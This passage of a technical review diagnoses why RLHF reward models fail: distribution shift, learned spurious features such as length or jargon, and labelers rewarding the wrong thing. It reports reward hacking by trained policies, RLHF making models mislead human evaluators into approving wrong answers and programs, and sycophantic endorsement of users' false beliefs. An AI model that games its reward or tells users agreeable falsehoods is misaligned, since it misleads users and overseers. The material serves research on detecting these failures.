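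*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's measured objective and its true one by splitting it into three parts: sampling error, error from reward shift, and error from capping extreme log-probability ratios when estimating the KL penalty (clipping). Sampling error shrinks with more prompts and responses. More data doesn't reduce the other two, so a very precise measurement of the average reward can still be wrong.

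For the shift part, let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, with rewards between 0 and 1. The average error on the current policy's responses is then at most

$$C\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]} \le C_{\text{prompt}}\; C_{\text{policy}}$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{now}}$ are the probabilities of a prompt and response in the training data and in current use. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ depends only on the change in prompts, and $C_{\text{policy}}$ only on the change in responses. If training raises the share of long tap answers from 10% to 50%, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is 1.67, and at 90% it is 2.85. If plumbing also grows from 10% to 50% of the prompts, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.67 too. With half the answers long, an error of 0.1 could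 then grow to 0.28.

This is a worst case, so the actual error may be smaller. If the reference policy writes 900-word answers once in 10,000 times and the current policy writes them half the time, $C$ is about 50. The limit on the average error is then 5, which is useless when rewards can't exceed 1. One also can't measure $\varepsilon$ directly from comparisons, as Tang and colleagues note.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

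Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for shift without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weight is the probability that the current policy writes both responses, divided by the probability that the reference policy does. Other researchers have applied similar weights to the DPO loss. If the share of long tap answers has risen from 10% to 50%, a pair of long answers gets a weight of 25, a mixed pair 2.8 and a pair of short answers 0.3. Averaged over enough pairs, the weighted loss on old data equals the ordinary loss on current data. Using the weights assumes that the prompts and the labelers' preferences haven't changed, so they correct only for response shift.

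As the policy moves, a few pairs soon get nearly all the weight. If the logarithm of each response's probability ratio is normally distributed and the policy has moved $K$ nats, $N$ weighted pairs are equivalent to only about $N e^{-4K}$ unweighted ones. The experiments used 278,496 pairs, which would be equivalent to about two unweighted pairs at 3 nats.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights. In their main language-model experiments, they cap the ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. They therefore retrain the reward model on almost the same loss as before.

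The full method nevertheless works much better than ordinary PPO. Over three random seeds on a summarization task, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to a gold model, compared with 62.9% for PPO. But the method makes other changes too. After each round, it resets PPO's value function (its estimate of expected reward) and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A separate experiment, with one run per row, tested these changes:

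| Training method | Reward model | KL penalty measured from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | Original policy | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | Original | Original policy | 60.0% |
| PPO with changed KL reference | Original | Previous round's policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | Retrained once | Previous round's policy | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | Retrained twice | Previous round's policy | 71.7% |

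Changing the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the three-round method, which leaves 4.2 points for retraining with weights, or 1.1 with the two-round result. In the three-seed experiment, the standard deviations were 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-round method, so a 4.2-point difference between single runs could be partly or entirely due to chance.

Even a real gain of 4.2 points wouldn't show that the weights were responsible. Retraining a reward model on the same data gives it somewhat different errors, as the ensemble experiments showed, so a policy can't keep exploiting the mistakes of the first one. The experiment lacks a control run that retrains the reward model on the same schedule with every weight set to 1.

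Stronger weighting didn't help consistently either. In another set of single runs, without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. At 0.03, the pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely has a weight of only 0.05, so the weights vary a lot. If reweighting were driving the improvement, win rates would probably show some trend as the exponent increased, although the extra noise from uneven weights could hide it.

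The run with the changed KL reference is also evidence against distribution shift as the main problem in this setup. It kept the original reward model but let the policy move further from its starting point, and the policy evaluated better under the gold model. The original reward model was evidently still useful at that distance. However, Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty alone in ordinary PPO helped less than their full method.

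### Collecting new comparisons each round

Collecting new labels on current responses is a more direct remedy and a better test. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole process four times. In each round, they had the latest policy generate pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, used a gold model to label the pairs, and trained a new reward model on the labels. In the main comparison, they then restarted policy training from the original supervised policy.

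The new reward model was trained on one of three sets of comparisons: the newest 1,000, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, or all of them. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high KL with all three sets.

Using only the newest comparisons keeps the number of labels constant, so that improvement must come from *which* responses the gold model compared. The equal-sized datasets of Bai and colleagues led to the same conclusion with human labels. Using all the comparisons worked better still, and it also beat the equal-sized sample from all rounds, so the additional benefit probably came from having more data. In this experiment, then, both distribution shift and a shortage of comparisons hurt the first reward model. The shortage isn't surprising, since 1,000 comparisons is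 below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found in their setup.

Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and measured how far their distributions differed. The difference shrank as the policy's responses came to resemble those in that round's comparisons, and grew again as the policy moved beyond them. Distribution shift should produce this pattern, and harder pairs can't, because the measure doesn't involve ranking pairs. However, the measure would show no difference for a proxy that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses.

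New comparisons brought smaller gains after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. Companies that use this approach have to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. For *Llama 2*, Meta gathered labels in weekly batches and collected new preferences on the latest model's outputs before each round of tuning.

Updating the reward model on current responses without new labels saves money but is a less informative test. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to help sort the policy's responses into good and bad examples, then trains the reward model on them. This can sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes. But if it overrates 900-word answers, those answers are likely to end up among the good examples, so a failure that persists after this update could still be due to shift.

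The choice of starting policy can also make the test misleading. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to long optimization, which made the policy's responses less varied and left it few different ones to learn from. A company that trains an already damaged policy with a new reward model may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that distribution shift wasn't the cause, so it should restart from the supervised model.

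## Testing whether the reward model learned the wrong feature

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even if labelers always choose the correct answer. Suppose they compare pairs of answers to repair questions. In 97% of the pairs, only the correct answer has numbered steps, and in the other 3%, only the wrong one does. A reward model that scores answers only by whether they have numbered steps then predicts 97% of held-out choices. A policy trained against it may use numbered steps in every answer, right or wrong.

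Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, use two features to describe the problem. The true reward depends on $z_1$ but not on $z_2$, and the two are highly correlated in the training data. For example, a simple reward model could be $\hat r = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ is 1 for a correct answer and $z_2$ is 1 for an answer with numbered steps. If the two features always appeared together, the predicted choice on every training pair would depend only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) would then fit equally well, however many such pairs there were. But between a correct answer without steps and a wrong answer with them, (2, 0) favors the correct answer by 2, (1, 1) gives a tie, and (0, 2) favors the wrong answer by 2.

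The reward model depends on numbered steps even before the policy changes, but this does little harm while numbered steps and correctness usually occur together. Distribution shift exposes the error, so labeling the policy's current responses would show falling agreement in this case too. If a wrong feature is the cause, though, the reward model's mistakes should correlate with that feature. They should also appear on the reference policy's answers when someone adds or removes the feature.

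### Ruling out the other causes

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) worked with simulated robots, where a formula gives the true reward. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. The team ran an expert policy with varying amounts of random action, recorded 324 attempts, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels and a policy on the reward model. They compared that policy with one trained directly on the true reward.

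In each cell below, the number for the policy trained on the learned reward comes first.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 vs. 3.4 | −42.7 vs. −5.6 | 10% vs. 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 vs. 124.0 | −27.4 vs. 128.9 | 60% vs. 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 vs. 10.3 | −47.2 vs. 248.4 | 1% vs. 97% |
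| HalfCheetah (running) | 99.7% | 190.6 vs. 816.0 | 1,236.7 vs. 3,446.6 | 33% vs. 86% |

For Reacher, the reward model's accuracy of 96.6% is evidence against a general shortage of data. The policy still failed, with a true reward of −42.7. The optimizer did not cause the failure, because it found a policy whose learned reward is far higher than the good policy's, at 45.0 against 3.4. That leaves an error in the learned reward as the cause.

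In HalfCheetah, the policy also did badly, but the learned reward was correctly higher for the good policy. Tien and colleagues attribute this failure to the reinforcement learning. More training or better settings might have fixed it.

The argument against a data shortage is the weakest step. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 44% to 60%. In Reacher, the same increase raised success only from 4% to 10%, and the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Tien and colleagues count both tasks as misidentified rewards, but a data shortage can contribute to misidentification, because a reward model can keep a wrong feature when too few comparisons contradict it. Differences in accuracy don't identify the cause either. In their experiments with imperfect labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies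 than others with 98.5%.

A company can copy most of this design without knowing the true reward. For each of a few hundred prompts, plumbers pick the best of several answers from the reference policy. The company pairs that answer with one from the fine-tuned policy, scores both with the reward model, and asks its usual labelers to choose between them.

| Reward model favors | Labelers favor | Likely cause |
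|---|---|---|
| The plumbers' pick | The plumbers' pick | The optimizer, or too strong a KL penalty |
| The policy's answer | The plumbers' pick | An error in the reward model |
| The policy's answer | The policy's answer | Labelers who reward something other than the goal |

Although Tien and colleagues didn't need the labelers' choices, because their labels came from the true reward, a company does, because the reward model's scores alone can't distinguish the last two rows. It also matters that the answers are chosen from the reference policy's own. Text written by a plumber might be so unlike the model's writing that the KL penalty would keep the policy from producing it, or that the reward model would score it wrongly.

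### Finding and removing the feature

To find the wrong feature, Tien and colleagues calculated how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. In Reacher, the reward rose a little with joint speed, because fast movement and high reward happened to be slightly correlated in the training data. The policy folded its arm and spun. Even a tiny weight on a feature can cause this if the policy can push the feature far outside its usual range. If each unit of speed added 0.1 to the reward, speeds of up to 3 in the training data would add at most 0.3, but a spin at 50 would add 5.

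The team then removed the distractor features, which are inputs that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint angles and speeds. When they retrained on the same comparisons, Reacher's performance improved drastically. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in. This is strong evidence that the distractors caused the failure, since nothing else changed.

Removing distractors didn't help with feeding because the reward model was misusing an input it needed. Nearly all recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. As a result, the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. If removing a feature doesn't help, the reward model may still be misusing one that remains.

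In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparison labels on the latest policy's behavior over 50 rounds, but performance stayed poor. However, they kept fine-tuning the same policy, and Wolf and colleagues later found that continuing from an over-optimized policy can hide the benefit of new labels.

Chen and colleagues had more success by choosing comparisons that separate the features. In their grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may reward standing still anywhere. Their method selects the recordings whose ranking should give the most information about the reward model's weights. In a task with lava to avoid, it raised the average return over five random seeds from 8.7 to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation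 from 12.8 to 2.0. Without the method, the spread was large because some seeds led to the right feature and others to the wrong one. The statistical evidence for the method is modest, but the spread suggests that a company can check for this problem with few resources by retraining its reward model with several seeds and looking for large differences in how the resulting policies behave. Like an ensemble, this check misses errors that all the seeds share.

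### Length as a wrong feature in language models

Researchers can't remove length from a response the way Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds, so they control for it in other ways. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this with 7-billion-parameter models, using human-labeled answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with machine-generated preferences (RLCD).

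One of their controls compares only responses of similar length. They sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket:

$$\text{gain not due to length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(\bar r_{b,\text{after}} - \bar r_{b,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bucket $b$, counting both models, and $n$ is the total. Suppose short tap answers score 1 and long ones 3, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 10% to 50%, the average reward rises by 0.8, but the gain within buckets is zero.

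Another control replaces the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators produced the win rates below by comparing each trained policy with the supervised model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
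| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Correlation after balancing the data by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is fragile because responses averaged 100 tokens before training and 230 after, so few length buckets contained many responses from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

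Training on the length-only reward must have changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's responses averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of just 48%. Even so, the control shows that a 58% win rate is no evidence that the reward model learned anything better than length.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerates the labelers' preference for length either, because correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how much it rises per token. A reward model that added 0.001 points per token and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1, even though it would predict almost even odds for most pairs.

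Balancing the data comes closest to removing a distractor. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the new policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and still beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time, which is good evidence that the reward model's reliance on length had been harmful there. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. It may have had little besides length to learn from, but the drop could also be due to balancing leaving fewer comparisons to train on. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed.

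### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct test is to change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. The company could add numbered steps to answers about taps, score both versions of each answer with the reward model, and ask labelers which version they prefer. If the reward model favors the versions with steps much more often than the labelers do, it has learned to overrate the steps.

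Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so researchers use a language model, which tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that rewriting a response to change its sentiment also fixed typos. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. If $y$ has no numbered steps, $y'$ is the rewrite with steps, and $y''$ is a rewrite of $y'$ that takes them out again, the estimated effect of the steps is

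$$r(x, y') - r(x, y'')$$

Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 for numbered steps and 0.5 for the polish that comes with any rewriting. If the original response scores 1.0, the version rewritten to add steps scores 1.7, and the version rewritten again to remove them scores 1.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a difference of 0.7, which is mostly polish. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.2, the correct effect of the steps.

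Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. Length probably violates the first assumption, because lengthening an answer tends to add claims and shortening it tends to remove them.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority counted as the human choice. Four reward models trained on the same public data also scored the pairs. The edits sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In one published example for length, the longer sentence about exercise also names jogging and cycling, recommends 30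 minutes a day and uses more technical words.

The study reports how often the reward models favor the edited version (skew) and how often they disagree with the human majority (miscalibration). Comparing the models' skew with people's is the better test for a wrong feature. If the models favor the edited version on a share $a$ of the pairs and people favor it on a share $b$, they must disagree on at least a share $|a-b|$. Any further disagreement is about individual pairs and doesn't show a general preference for the feature.

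On the flattery pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about 41% of the time, yet favored flattery slightly less often than people did. Their strong preference for lists matched people's almost exactly. But they favored jargon and vagueness far more often than people did, and disagreed with people on over half of those pairs. Some of that gap could come from scoring, because participants could declare a tie, and the published formula counts a tie as a vote against the edited version.

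The reward model's preference for jargon may have come from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, labelers chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it. They may have chosen those responses slightly more often because the content was better. However, different people judged the edited pairs and labeled the training data, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. A company can avoid this uncertainty by having its original labelers judge the edited pairs with the original instructions.

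Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to fix the reward models. They added a feature such as jargon to rejected responses, then trained the models to prefer the original chosen responses over the edited ones. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the reward models hadn't been too favorable to begin with. Because the feature was always added to the rejected response, the models learned to penalize it. Adding it to chosen responses equally often would teach them to ignore it.

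### Reading features from the comparisons

One-feature pairs test only features that someone already suspects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract suspects from the comparisons before any reward model exists. They convert both responses in a pair to numerical vectors and take the difference. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model reads pairs where a feature is strong and puts it into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the labelers' choices when the difference in length $\ell$ stays fixed:

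$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

On average over seven datasets, these features gave about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved.

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even from good labels. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. The labelers probably had nothing against sustainability, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. In the examples that Movva and colleagues inspected, sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to users who ask about it.

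Users of the chatbot-comparison site LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of harmful content. The researchers tested the effect of this feature by reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, without significantly changing its other scores. In this case the problem was in the votes themselves, but the same experiment can test any suspected feature.

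Without such an experiment, the features are only known to correlate with labelers' choices. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their vectors are unlikely to capture correctness. If the company used the method on repair advice, it might conclude that labelers like numbered steps when they were really choosing correct answers. The company can still use the method to find candidate features, then test each one with pairs of answers that differ only in that feature.

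### Finding rewarded patterns during training

Some features become a problem only when the policy starts to exploit them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) therefore look for them while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt, and lists bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. A judge model then checks every new response for all the listed habits, and the training code subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one the judge finds.

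They trained a model with 35 billion parameters to write counseling replies, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but the score on an outside counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and ended at 3.37. With the penalties, the benchmark score ended at 3.80. Two other judge models also rated the same conversations and scored the penalized policy well above the unpenalized one.

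Without penalties, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". In a separate creative-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic". These patterns don't prove that the reward model learned a wrong feature, because the psychologists may have liked "Okay" too. The word is harmless in a single reply. The harm comes from repeating it across replies, which a score for one reply can't measure. When the team trained on multi-turn conversations, which included earlier replies in the reward model's input, the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

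Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a preferred reply that showed none of the listed habits and a rejected reply that showed at least one, and retrained the model on these plus the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy on the retrained reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

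The habits found in this second run were mostly different, so Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits after old ones are fixed. That is plausible, but some old habits also came back. Both published lists include asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before asking a question, and lecturing on clinical reasons. The paper doesn't report how often each old habit appeared under the new reward model, so it's unclear how much the retraining fixed.

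How the team chose the new pairs may explain part of the failure. They required preferred replies to score in the top quarter under the *original* reward model, so any of its errors that the list didn't mention could carry over. Many of the listed habits were also forms of wordiness, and one of the new habits was replying with a word or two, such as "Night." This could be the same kind of overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw with lists and flattery. If the team had scored pairs that differed in only one listed habit, both before and after retraining, they would have seen which preferences disappeared, survived or reversed.

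## Testing whether the labelers reward something other than the goal

A reward model can reproduce the labelers' choices perfectly and still favor bad answers if the labelers favor them. This is a conceptual mismatch on the labelers' side. When this happens, the proxy reward and fresh ratings from the same labelers rise together during training, while a more reliable measure, such as plumbers' ratings of plumbing advice, falls. If only the reward model were wrong, the fresh ratings wouldn't keep rising with the proxy reward.

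More labels of the same kind make the proxy match the wrong target more closely. In the tap example, each labeler has a 55% chance of picking the long, unsafe answer. With eleven labels on that pair, the short answer has a 37% chance of winning the majority by luck, but with 1,001 labels, the chance is below 0.1%. Majority votes also remove random label noise but strengthen any mistake that most labelers share.

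The company therefore needs a measure that doesn't contain the labelers' mistakes. It can ask experts, give labelers more time or better tools, or use tasks with checkable answers. It can also compare its written criteria with the choices labelers made.

### Relabeling by experts

For this test, plumbers judge several hundred pairs of answers that the usual labelers have already judged. They follow the same instructions and don't see the earlier choices. Many of the pairs should contain one answer from the fine-tuned policy and one from the reference policy. If the labelers prefer the fine-tuned policy's answers and the plumbers prefer the reference policy's, the labels probably rewarded something other than the goal.

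The raw agreement between the two groups is hard to interpret, because members of each group also disagree among themselves. If two experts agree at rate $a_E$, two labelers at rate $a_L$, and an expert and a labeler at rate $c$, the following ratio corrects for that:

$$\rho = \frac{2c-1}{\sqrt{(2a_E-1)(2a_L-1)}}$$

This extends the correction for labelers' random errors, from the test for distribution shift, to two groups of people. If the groups have the same preferences and differ only in how often they make random errors, $\rho$ is 1. With $a_E = 80\%$ and $a_L = 73\%$, $c$ would then be 76%. If the company measures 62% instead, $\rho$ is 0.46, and random errors alone can't explain the gap. But $\rho$ also falls below 1 when the groups find different pairs difficult, even if their majorities agree on every pair, so the company should read the pairs on which the majorities differ.

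Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported such a gap in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a GPT-2 model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels in which a person picked the best of four summaries. The policy learned to copy text from the posts and articles. Distribution shift is an unlikely explanation, because they kept collecting labels on the latest policy's summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

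| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Labelers preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred the text's first three sentences to a human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Accurate summaries from the policy | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries from a supervised model | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

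Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not judging the quality the team had in mind. Labelers could work fast by mainly checking whether a summary copied the text.

Whether the policy failed depends on the goal, though. The researchers judged accuracy themselves and found that copying improved it a lot. The policy did worse than the supervised model on both datasets by ROUGE, a score for word overlap with human-written summaries. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but none about copying. A company in this position may need better instructions more than better labelers, and it should write down its goal before it brings in experts, who will otherwise judge by their own preferences.

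When choosing one of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed 46% of the time. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The labelers could have been using different standards from the researchers or taking less care, and checking how often labelers agreed with one another would help distinguish these explanations.

Experts can mislead in other ways too. Plumbers may prefer terse answers that assume knowledge the user lacks. Their choices may also differ from the labelers' only because the company paid them to spend longer on each pair. To check for that, some of the original labelers should repeat the task with the same time and pay as the experts.

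### More time and better tools

A company can randomly give some labelers three minutes per pair and others thirty. If the preference for the long tap answer disappears with more time, the labelers were rushing. If it remains, they may not know enough about plumbing, or they may prefer long answers. Letting them look things up in repair manuals tests whether they lack knowledge. Giving them an AI assistant is riskier, because they may simply accept its judgments, and the new ranking would reflect the assistant's preferences rather than theirs.

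Tools for checking outputs don't help if labelers use them to check the wrong cases. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could run each program and write their own tests, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the tests were simple. One incorrect program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

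The people judging answers about long passages used up their three minutes for both models, so the time limit probably affected their judgments. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes more time would have prevented.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Where correct answers are known, the company can measure how often labelers approve of wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of correct answers, $t$ the approval rate for correct answers and $f$ the approval rate for wrong ones. Then

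$$\text{approval} = q\,t + (1-q)\,f$$

If 60% of repair answers are correct and labelers approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, overall approval is 64%. If training raises $f$, the approval rate for wrong answers, to 65% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 74%, although still only 60% of the answers are correct.

Wen and colleagues found roughly this. For question answering, they also tried a second reward model, trained on judgments of answers to this kind of question.

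| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. Without that restriction, $f$ could rise just because training corrected the answers to easy questions and left wrong answers to hard ones, which people find harder to judge.

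Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded correctness directly. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. So the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, made wrong answers this persuasive.

The source of that flaw is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code for the question-answering experiment and found that it cut off each passage after 482 tokens, when the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. Because the policy mostly couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could reward little besides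 plausible arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They restored the passages, switched to a newer Llama model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the proxy reward rose. In the original experiment, it had fallen slightly, by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

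Wen and colleagues answered that the information was missing by design, because real evaluators can't check a long text in a few minutes either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they can't rule out that a policy that is right 72% of the time became more persuasive about the other 28%.

The critique is convincing on the point that matters most for diagnosis. The reward model didn't have access to the passage that people could consult, and this caused at least part of the failure in question answering. Better labelers wouldn't have fixed that error, which was in the learning part. People did approve more wrong answers, but that is weak evidence that labelers' mistakes caused the training to go wrong.

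The programming result is more credible. Its training code had a smaller defect, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment. The reward in the experiment was modeled on a habit Wen and colleagues had observed in their evaluators, who trusted a few simple tests.

Checkable tasks may not resemble the tasks that matter. Labelers who can't tell which way a valve closes may still judge well whether an explanation is clear. Labelers may also recognize test questions and take more care with them.

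### Written criteria and actual choices

Labelers may mostly reward a confident tone even when the company's instructions tell them to put correctness first. The company can check this with a regression like that of Movva and colleagues, but using features it names in advance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful they were, how polite they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these judgments predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features,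 though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

However, users are often right, so correct answers will often agree with them. The regression is supposed to separate agreement from truth, but it relies on GPT-4's labels for what is true. If GPT-4 missed some errors that the labelers noticed, the regression could have attributed part of their preference for truth to agreement. A mismatch with the written criteria can also mean that the criteria are incomplete. For example, rejecting rude answers isn't a mistake just because no rule mentions rudeness.

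### Agreeable falsehoods

When a user is wrong, an answer cannot both agree with the user and be true. A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that people use only ten percent of their brains, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then had crowdworkers and the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 choose between answers.

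The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and they compared sycophantic answers only with explained corrections. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

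No labeler judged the pairs behind the 95% figure, so the figure isn't evidence about labelers. It may partly reflect a preference for detail, because the bare corrections had none. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer but still favors the sycophantic answers, because the team picked each of them as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model and made no such effort for the corrections. The experiment shows that people can prefer a well-written falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary labeling.

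It also doesn't show that people like flattery. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they had no internet access, so they were probably just convinced. Fact-checking tools might help with that kind of mistake, but they would help less with a user who enjoys being told he is right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such preferences change a policy. For a given prompt, take every pair of one answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it, weighted by how often the reference policy writes them. Let $B$ be the average log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer:

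$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}{P(\text{correcting} \succ \text{agreeing})}\right]$$

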